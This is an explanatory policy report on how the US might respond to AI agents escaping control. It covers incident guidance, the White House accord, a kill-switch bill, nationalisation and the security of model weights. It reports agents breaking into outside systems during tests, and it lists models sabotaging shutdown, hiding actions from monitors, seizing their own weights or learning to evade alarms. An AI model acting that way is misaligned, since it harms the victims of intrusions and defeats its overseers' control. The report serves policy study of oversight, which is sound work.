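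Several agencies had a claim to lead the response. CISA helps the victims of cyber attacks, the FBI investigates them, the NSA understands the techniques, and the Commerce Department's testing centre knows the models. None of them could order OpenAI to switch off its agents. Commerce could perhaps have sent another letter like the one that took Claude Fable 5 off the market, but export law restricts who may receive a technology and doesn't stop an American company from running a model on its own machines. The NSA's tests under Executive Order 14409 wouldn't have helped much, because they cover models nearing release and these agents escaped during the companies' internal work.

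The gap was foreseeable. In July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argued for emergency protocols for when human oversight fails to restrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. In its AI Action Plan that same month, the White House told NIST to include AI in the government's standard guidance on responding to incidents.

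### Ten voluntary practices

NIST, the NSA and CISA published that guidance on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, and introduces an official term, "SI control incident", for an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident. The term also covers actions that don't involve hacking, such as making an unauthorised payment. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

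The advice assumes that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" mistakes in their surroundings. Companies should therefore give an agent only the access it needs and route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, which might well have caught Anthropic's accidental connection to the internet. They should keep agents away from the logs and monitoring software, and take particular care with any route by which an agent could copy model weights. If agents misbehave, the company should stop them, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. It should restart them only after checking that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

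One recommendation specific to AI is that, if an incident happens during training, the company should make sure its fix does not teach the model to repeat the behaviour or hide it better. If a developer simply penalised every action that set off an alarm, the model might learn to evade alarms.

The agencies ask companies to notify everyone whose systems an AI agent compromised, including those it only passed through. They also ask companies to voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, after making any reports the law requires. A company that ignores these requests breaks no law, but National Law Review expects the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, in which case a victim's lawyer could ask why the company had not followed them.

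The Mitiga co-founder complains mainly that the practices address companies running agents and offer little to the organisations those agents break into. He points out that many businesses delete their logs after 90 days. Australia heard from OpenAI on day 84, which would have left six days to save the earliest evidence on that schedule. Companies that learned of Gemini's May breach after four months would have been about a month too late.

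He also objects to the definition of "uninstructed", which excludes anything an attacker tricked an agent into doing, for instance with commands hidden in a web page. The distinction is useful to engineers, who need different fixes for a model that misbehaves on its own and one that has been tricked, but it matters much less to the victim. It would also be a poor basis for a reporting rule, because a company may need weeks to find out which of the two happened.

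In November NIST announced further work, including a revision of its core incident guidance that may treat attacks on AI separately from harm caused by AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from the agency's earlier workshop of more than 400 participants that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. If so, the automatic shutdowns in the October practices matter more than contacting the federal government.

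### The accord's four layers

The White House Accord of 29 September relies on the companies to supervise themselves. Business Standard describes four layers of control:

1. Engineers monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure it does not get into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
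3. An outside auditor or evaluator tests the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and sees that managers act on them.

Six companies signed the accord with Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding". The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

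On 3 December, officials and the companies set the first deadlines. By the end of the year, the signatories are to form internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day, CNA reported.

These practices would be useful, and an outside auditor might have noticed that Anthropic's simulation, which was supposed to be offline, was connected to the internet. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord prescribes no common method of testing. Financial auditing had a similar weakness until the collapse of the energy company Enron, after which Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The accord also sends every report to more senior people within the same company. None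 of its four layers requires anyone to tell the government or a victim that an agent has escaped.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is a committee of senior officials chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, though Trump had earlier talked of modelling it on the Space Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

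The Super Intelligence Force's charter requires it to review the risks of AI and how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents. It must also recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That phrase limits the Force to rearranging powers that agencies already have. A duty to report or a power to order a shutdown would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

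The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its report, due on 12 February 2027. That week its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. They did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord, and Michael took on designing a system for AI developers to warn the government early of breaches and other problems.

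On 12 November Michael told the group about progress on national standards for such reports. Members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks against them without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law on sharing cyber information, which gives some legal protection, was due to expire in December, so the government risked losing one source of warnings while it was still designing another.

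By early December, the Force had held meetings, issued a warning and set some dates for the accord. It had not announced a compulsory reporting rule, and it is unclear what the Force would do to a company that ignored the warning.

Michael is an odd choice to run the reporting system. He wrote the memo that justified labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he was still defending that label in November. Anthropic would be reporting embarrassing failures to the official who tried to shut it out of defence work, and other developers would be reporting theirs to a large customer. American aviation solved a similar problem in the 1970s. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences, so NASA collected the reports confidentially instead.

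### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers to report a covered incident to the government within 15 days of learning of it. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a company to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

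The government would not get a switch of its own. Each company would have to keep the ability to block users, cut a model's computing power, disable particular functions or turn the model off, and would carry out any order itself. Anadolu sets out the main terms:

| Question | Rule in the bill |
|---|---|
| Which systems? | Those whose development used computing worth more than $100 million |
| Which companies? | Those that offer such a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
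| What allows an order? | For example, a model that sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from monitors or gains access to its own weights, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage |
| How strong an order? | In proportion to the danger, so limits on access may come before a shutdown |
| What can the company do? | Ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, then go to the D.C. Circuit, but obey in the meantime |
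| What are the fines? | Up to $2 million a day for general breaches and $20 million a day for defying an order |

The larger fine would hurt a company that only just qualified, since yearly revenue of $500 million is about $1.4 million a day. A developer with yearly revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day and could pay the fine from a few hours' sales. It would probably obey anyway, because it would lose customers in a public fight over a dangerous model.

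The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Its emergency powers mostly concern behaviour outside structured testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. One of the two models was also unreleased, so it may have earned nothing that counted towards the $500 million. Lieu and Moran could fix this by applying the bill to any system that reaches an outsider's computers, whatever the developer was doing with it.

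Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that a government order would come fast enough to stop a break-in. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might treat the legal minimum as good enough and stop competing on safety. He is probably right about speed, since OpenAI didn't learn of the Hugging Face attack until at least a week after it ended. But an order could have kept similar agents switched off until outsiders had checked the repairs, and OpenAI's agents did cause further incidents. The requirement to build and maintain the controls would be useful even if no Secretary issued an order.

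The bill does not seem to have passed either chamber by early December. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to pass it without the usual procedure on 16 September, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The House bill largely addresses this concern through its cost and revenue thresholds.

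### An intelligence chief or a civilian regulator?

There are good reasons to involve an intelligence chief. When Hugging Face announced its intrusion, the public could not tell whether the culprit was a criminal gang, a foreign government or a runaway program. Intelligence agencies have experience working this out, and it could be dangerous if officials mistook a Chinese company's stray agent for a deliberate attack by China. Clayton can also see classified reports and reach the president quickly, and he could start at once, whereas a new regulator would need a law and a budget.

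Jay Clayton has no background in the technology industry, but he has experience with enforcement. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Securities and Exchange Commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while he chaired it, with penalties and repayments of more than $10 billion. At the commission he had a statute to enforce, investigators and the power to take companies to court, but as Director of National Intelligence he has no comparable authority over an AI developer.

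His instructions are a bigger problem than his powers. Trump told the Force to keep the United States leading the world in AI, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". An official with that goal will find it hard to tell the leading American company to stop training for a month. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it up, partly because critics thought it was too lenient with the industry.

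Intelligence offices are also not used to sharing their findings with outsiders, and a hospital or foreign health agency needs to know soon after a break-in what the AI agent accessed or changed. A civilian body could publish its findings, as American accident investigators do after a plane crash, so that other developers could avoid the same mistake.

No civilian agency is ready to handle these break-ins. CAISSI has the right expertise, but it is small and cannot demand anything from a company. Under the best arrangement, companies would have a short legal deadline to report incidents to a properly funded civilian centre. The centre would pass anything that looked like a foreign operation to Clayton's agencies, which are good at that work. Homeland Security would hold the shutdown power, as Lieu and Moran propose, and a court would quickly review its use. Companies would not have to report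 their failures to the Pentagon.

Clayton could use his February report to list every known break-in, with the dates when the company discovered it and when it told the government and the victim. This list would be useful, and he could publish it without Congress.

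## Could the government take over the development of superintelligence?

A president probably cannot take over OpenAI or Anthropic by order. Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners, and those two companies alone would cost about as much as the US spends on defence in two to three years. Some politicians and writers want public ownership anyway, and one well-known forecast predicts that a government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028.

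The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic brought the subject into public debate, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* It also complains that the word "nationalization" can hide as much as it explains. That is fair, because people use it for at least four arrangements:

| Form | Who owns the companies | Who sets the goals | American precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
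| Consortium | Private shareholders, who pool some work in a joint body with the state | The joint body | Sematech, which 14 chip firms and the Pentagon funded from 1987 |
| Contractor model | Private shareholders | The state, for the work it pays for | Boeing's bombers |
| Gradual control | Private shareholders | The companies, within more and more rules | Nuclear power after 1954 |
| Outright ownership | The state | The state | The Manhattan Project's plants |

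Sam Altman has described to OpenAI's staff an international version of the consortium, an idea he credited to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The big developers would merge into one body or work under it, and that body would supply models to member countries, as the CERN laboratory serves European physics. Inc. Russia, which relays a report by The Information, does not suggest that Altman endorsed the plan. It adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a joint standards body but disagree on key questions, so a voluntary merger looks a long way off.

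### The forecast of a government project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would step in. He expected AI to improve so quickly that officials would eventually see it as a decisive military technology. A frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories might convince them. Congress would then appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

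Aschenbrenner thought the government could take over without literal nationalisation. He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between the government, the AI developers and the cloud companies that own the computers. He noted that even this would be unusually private for such a dangerous technology, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one.

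He had two main arguments besides safety. The first is that a start-up cannot protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service that makes stealing them its top priority. The second is that if superintelligence turns out to be the most powerful weapon in the world, an elected government should command it, as it does the army, and not a chief executive. The first argument supports government help with security, which a company could accept without giving up control. The second supports a takeover, but it depends on superintelligence being as powerful as he expects.

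Some of the events he expected to trigger a takeover have happened roughly when he predicted. Claude Mythos found thousands of software flaws, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own. The US government responded with voluntary tests, an accord and a committee. The developers still compete, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so a government would now have to deal with many more owners.

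His forecast runs until 2028, so it has not yet failed. It is also hard to prove wrong, since a big enough defence contract might count as "functionally a project of the national security state". A fairer test is whether rival developers merge their research or move it to a site under government guard. Neither seems to have happened yet.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every area of thought. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. Despite the program's name, AI, cloud and data-centre companies would remain private and work under multi-year government contracts. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects a "DX rating", the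 highest priority under the Defense Production Act (Rinko, 2024, *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*).

The commission worried that China would build AGI first. USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) describes "new type" militias inside Chinese enterprises, made up of civilians with skills in fields such as robotics and AI. This is evidence that Beijing is preparing to mobilise private-sector staff in a war, but not that it has a crash programme to build AGI.

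### Control without ownership

Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in 2024 that a single government project was unlikely. It expected "soft nationalisation", in which the government keeps adding controls as its security worries grow and buys a company only as a last resort. The group listed 13 sets of possible measures, from milder ones such as permanent government liaisons in the laboratories to stronger ones such as security clearances for researchers, federal approval of customers and government seats on the board. In the most extreme of its three invented scenarios, the government does buy a company outright, but the company is a biotech start-up whose software can design bioweapons.

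The term "soft nationalisation" is too broad to be very useful. Airlines must accept inspections and licensing, but nobody calls them nationalised. It makes more sense to reserve the term for cases where officials decide what a company builds or whom it may serve. By that standard, there were two cases in the United States in June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models and the administration reportedly approved OpenAI's customers one by one. Both ended within three weeks, and the companies continued to choose their own research.

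This forecast has fit events better so far than the others made in 2024. Its weak point is the assumption that officials will keep weighing costs as they would with any other industry. A government that believed superintelligence was months away, and feared losing control of it, could decide that lawsuits and falling share prices hardly mattered.

The government could also gain some influence by taking shares in AI companies. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites press reports that, by June 2026, senior officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about federal stakes or profit-sharing. In 2025 the Trump administration had already taken about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions. CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, sees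 such deals as part of a single pattern. A golden share gives much more control for the money, because a tenth of the ordinary shares is expensive and can easily be outvoted.

### Proposals for public ownership

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, mentions nationalisation by name. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

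The department would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", including "potential nationalization". The bill gives no power to carry these out, so Congress would have to vote again. The bill's definition of superintelligence is looser than the usual technical one. A system would qualify if it could work on its own for long periods, match humans at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that might escape human control. Some researchers would say such a system is close.

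The clause on handing over weights may matter more than the one on nationalisation, because a later Congress could take over development much faster if the Energy Department already held a copy of every frontier model. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the bill as a foundation for controlling dangerous AI. According to a June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill had not moved since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

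Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman would go further and have the government take them without paying. He argued for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), then in a fuller version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), because many readers had thought he was proposing a bailout. Ackerman considers AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He cites a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

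Ackerman also objects that AI is "embedding itself within the Security State". A government seizure would not obviously help with that, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are part of the government. His plan needs a civilian owner that could refuse these agencies, and he would have to persuade Congress to create one.

### The case against state control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning government ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, by which he means federal stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that nobody knows in advance which AI ideas will work. Competing firms find out by trying them, he says, whereas officials who part-owned the industry would have to choose which firms and methods to support. He thinks broad taxes and general regulations could deal with the real problems.

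Thierer's argument is a strong objection to merging the laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another, and a single project that chose the wrong method would have no domestic rival whose progress could reveal the mistake. Federal stakes create a different problem, because a government with shares in OpenAI would be regulating OpenAI's competitors. Thierer's argument is weaker if the aim is to stop or slow superintelligence, since the government would then want to avoid faster discovery.

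Other critics argue from history. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, credit American success in technology to light regulation. *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, from the technology trade group NetChoice, makes the same argument about the American-led internet. But the internet grew out of a network the Pentagon paid for, so its history better supports public research followed by private competition. An opinion piece in The Hill opposes reviving the Atomic Energy Commission's model, in which the government would own AI infrastructure and private companies would operate it, on the grounds that similar policies stifled innovation before.

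The dispute crosses party lines. The Hawley bill has a sponsor from each party, and Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Trump's supporters for accepting federal stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

### Would the courts allow a seizure?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize the mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither provided it.

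Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when he went against its will. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided not to.

A president who wanted to seize OpenAI would also struggle to find a statute that authorized it. Ackerman suggests the Defense Production Act, but Congress let that act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. An old provision on military conscription lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order to supply the armed forces. It was written for factories and mines that produce physical goods, and it requires the government to pay. Government lawyers could try to stretch it to cover a data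 centre, but they would have trouble making it cover a whole company.

Judges might defer more to a president who said that an AI system was about to escape human control, though in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills within two months, while American soldiers were fighting in Korea. The bigger problem for an AI company is that it might win too late. The steel companies got their mills back in working order, but by the time a court ruled for OpenAI, officials could have copied the weights and learned how its engineers trained them, and a court order could not erase that knowledge.

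Congress could give the government the authority it lacks, as it did for the railways in the First World War. President Woodrow Wilson took control of them in December 1917 under a 1916 law, and Congress promised the owners roughly their average earnings of the previous three years. The owners got their railways back in 1920. The Democratic majorities that take office in January seem very unlikely to give Trump the same power over AI companies unless something has badly frightened them.

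Even with a statute, the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use, which courts normally take to mean market value. The government could not avoid paying by copying the model weights instead of taking the company's shares. In a 1984 case involving Monsanto, a chemical company, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and model weights are probably trade secrets. Ackerman's proposed seizure without payment would therefore need a constitutional amendment. He acknowledges that France paid industrialists huge sums when it nationalised their companies in the 1980s. The French government had to raise its first offer after the Constitutional Council found it too low.

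Taking over the private development of superintelligence would cost the government trillions, but regulating it would be much cheaper. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an anonymous web essay, says that courts decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking by considering how much it costs the owner, how far it upsets investors' reasonable expectations, and what kind of action the government took. The essay suggests that caps on computing, or an order to share models, could qualify if they made private AI development unviable. Owners seldom win such cases, though, and since the 1880s the Supreme Court has generally let governments ban a harmful business without compensating its owners. A ban on training superintelligence might therefore cost the Treasury very little.

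### What would it cost?

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. By late September it was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale, according to *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), an essay hostile to the company. That would value Anthropic at $813 billion if the shares sold were 10% of the total, or about $1.63 trillion if they were 5%. For comparison, Congress authorised roughly $900 billion for national defence in fiscal 2026.

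| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $1,400 billion |
| Anthropic | $813 billion | $1,626 billion |
| Both companies | $1,665 billion | $3,026 billion |
| Years of defence spending | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The government would borrow the money rather than use three years of the defence budget. At 4.5%, interest would cost between $75 billion and $136 billion a year, or 8% to 15% of that budget. Any profits the companies made would cover part of the interest. As Aschenbrenner points out, Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks when Covid struck, so the price alone would not stop a frightened government.

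The sum leaves out some large items, including Anthropic's spending commitments. Day puts these at about $900 billion, and a new owner would have to honour them or negotiate its way out. Google and Meta would also keep building frontier models. The government could hardly buy Google's AI laboratory without the rest of Google, because the company has built its models into its search engine and office software.

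Buying a bare majority of both companies would cost between $850 billion and $1.5 trillion, about half as much as buying them outright. Taking temporary control, as the government did with the railways, would mean paying for lost earnings instead of the whole company. A crash in AI shares would make all of these options cheaper, and a failing company might ask for rescue, as General Motors did before the government took a majority of it in 2009. That would be the bailout Ackerman says he does not want, but it is probably the most likely way for the government to end up owning a leading AI developer.

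### Staff, data centres and customers

If the government bought an AI company, it would get less than the share price suggests, because researchers can quit and the Constitution forbids forced labour. Paying market value would make them more likely to leave, since many own shares and would become rich from the sale. Security clearance requirements would exclude others, because the government normally grants clearances only to citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but vetting them would take months, and any with close family in China might not pass.

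These problems are smaller under the contractor model. A private contractor can pay far more than a government department. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few hundred people matter most, the government could pay 300 of them $10 million each for $3 billion a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of buying their employers. He also expects AI to be doing most of the research by then, so staff would be much less able to obstruct a takeover by quitting.

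An AI developer's staff could resign after a government takeover, but its physical assets would remain. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that AI developers increasingly resemble heavy industry, with land, grid connections, gas turbines and enormous numbers of chips. Governments have long experience of redirecting such assets in an emergency. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A government that took over only the two developers would acquire leases on that computing rather than the hardware, and might have to use other powers to make the cloud companies keep serving it.

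Some of the computers are also abroad. For example, OpenAI and its partners have been building a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi. The US government could order an American company to stop using it, but could not send officials to take over the building without the Emirati government's agreement. It would still have some influence, because the site depends on American chips and future shipments need export licences.

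Hundreds of millions of people already use the models that the government would want to control. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to flourish once the danger has passed, as Boeing's work on bombers led to its first jet airliner, but Boeing's passengers never depended on the bombers. Many foreign businesses would stop using a chatbot owned by the US government. At home, the government might have to defend the chatbot's refusals against First Amendment challenges. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that Amtrak, the passenger railway that Congress created, counts as part of the government for free-speech purposes, and a state-owned OpenAI could easily fall under the same rule.

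The state could instead build its own computing capacity. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim points to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that grew out of a government dam after Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for the site. A similar public body could run models for defence and science on its own machines, without the government having to seize anything. This would not give the government control over what private developers do.

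### How the Genesis Mission differs

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a government AI project, but it does not take over private AI development. Trump's order of November 2025 told the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. Researchers are meant to use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

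These companies joined by agreement and kept their staff, customers and model weights. The goal is faster progress in fields such as fusion energy and new materials, and the order does not direct anyone to build superintelligence. It also tells the department to write policies on who owns the resulting inventions and how to protect trade secrets, which would hardly be necessary if the government owned the companies.

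The mission could still make a later takeover easier. It gives the Energy Department practice in running company models on secure government computers, and the weapons laboratories already know how to vet staff and guard secrets. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the same department for their testing programme. If Congress wanted a government project, it would probably start with this department and use the companies as contractors.

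## Would closer state control make superintelligence safer?

A lawful, affordable takeover could still make superintelligence more dangerous. Supporters of closer state control mainly argue that security agencies would keep foreign spies away from the model weights, and that a single project would end a race in which companies neglect safety to finish first. Opponents reply that other governments would see such a project as a threat and might hurry to catch up or even attack it. The evidence about theft is good, because spies and hackers have stolen secrets from well-defended organisations for decades. The claims about racing and deterrence rest on models and analogies, since nobody has built a superintelligence.

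### Five levels of protection against theft

The usual standard for protecting a model comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with guns, and found that attackers had already used most of them against real targets. They defined five security levels (SLs), each based on the attackers it should probably stop.

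| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Stronger logins, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
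| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. The experts largely agreed on what the first two levels require but hardly agreed on the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no defence could seriously hinder a great power's top-priority operation.

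No leading developer seems to have published its security level. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research group FAR.AI, could offer only a personal estimate, and mentioned that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A company that allows this fails one of the SL2 measures. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, or insiders with special access. That would put it below SL4 and arguably below SL3. Events in the summer of 2026 gave little reason to think that companies had caught up. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a careful spy is harder to notice than 700 agents. However, an insecure test environment does not prove that the weights were also badly guarded.

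Security agencies know how foreign services recruit employees and break into networks, so they could help a company by vetting its staff, testing its defences and warning it about particular spies. None of this requires the government to own the company. Agencies also lose secrets. RAND counts several US intelligence agencies among the victims of severe breaches, and the NSA's hacking tools leaked online in 2017.

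Security measures hinder research far more at the strictest levels. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. This would hamper safety researchers, who often need to look inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. RAND suggests giving these researchers restricted software tools that let them work on the weights but not copy them.

RAND's experts also argued heatedly about limits on how fast data can leave a system, perhaps because such limits work well for a secret research model with a few hundred users but badly for a commercial chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out only ten gigabytes a day. A thief would need 200 days to copy the model. But ten gigabytes hold fewer than two billion words, so a service with 100 million daily users could send each of them only about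 17 words a day. If the company installed a thousand such connections to serve them, a thief who controlled them all could copy the model in about five hours.

Even if a company guarded its model weights perfectly, its ideas would still be exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines training methods and design know-how, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some of them can leak in a brief chat. To contain them, agencies would have to control what researchers say and whom they meet, and those controls would drive away more staff than any other state security measure.

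### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a weaker team can win by taking more risks. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

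A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so it doesn't mind who wins if e is 0 and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected added risk, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). If this exceeds 1, they choose complete safety.

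Armstrong and colleagues derived the overall probability of disaster for three states of knowledge:

| What each team knows | Probability of disaster | If µ is large |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en) | 0, once µ ≥ en |
| Its own capability | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ], once µ ≥ en − e + 1 |
| Every team's capability | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] | Add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ], once µ ≥ e |

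Now suppose that three American developers and one Chinese developer are racing, and that µ is 1. The Americans do not much mind losing to one another but dread losing to China. The model allows only one level of enmity, so we can use 0.5 as a rough average. The US government then merges the three American teams.

| Race | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
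|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| Two teams, enmity still 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The merger removes only the mild rivalries and leaves the bitter one, so average enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. When the teams know nothing, the risk depends only on the number of teams multiplied by their average enmity, so halving the number of teams doesn't help if enmity doubles. When they know everything, the merger makes disaster more likely. It would make everyone safer if enmity stayed at 0.5.

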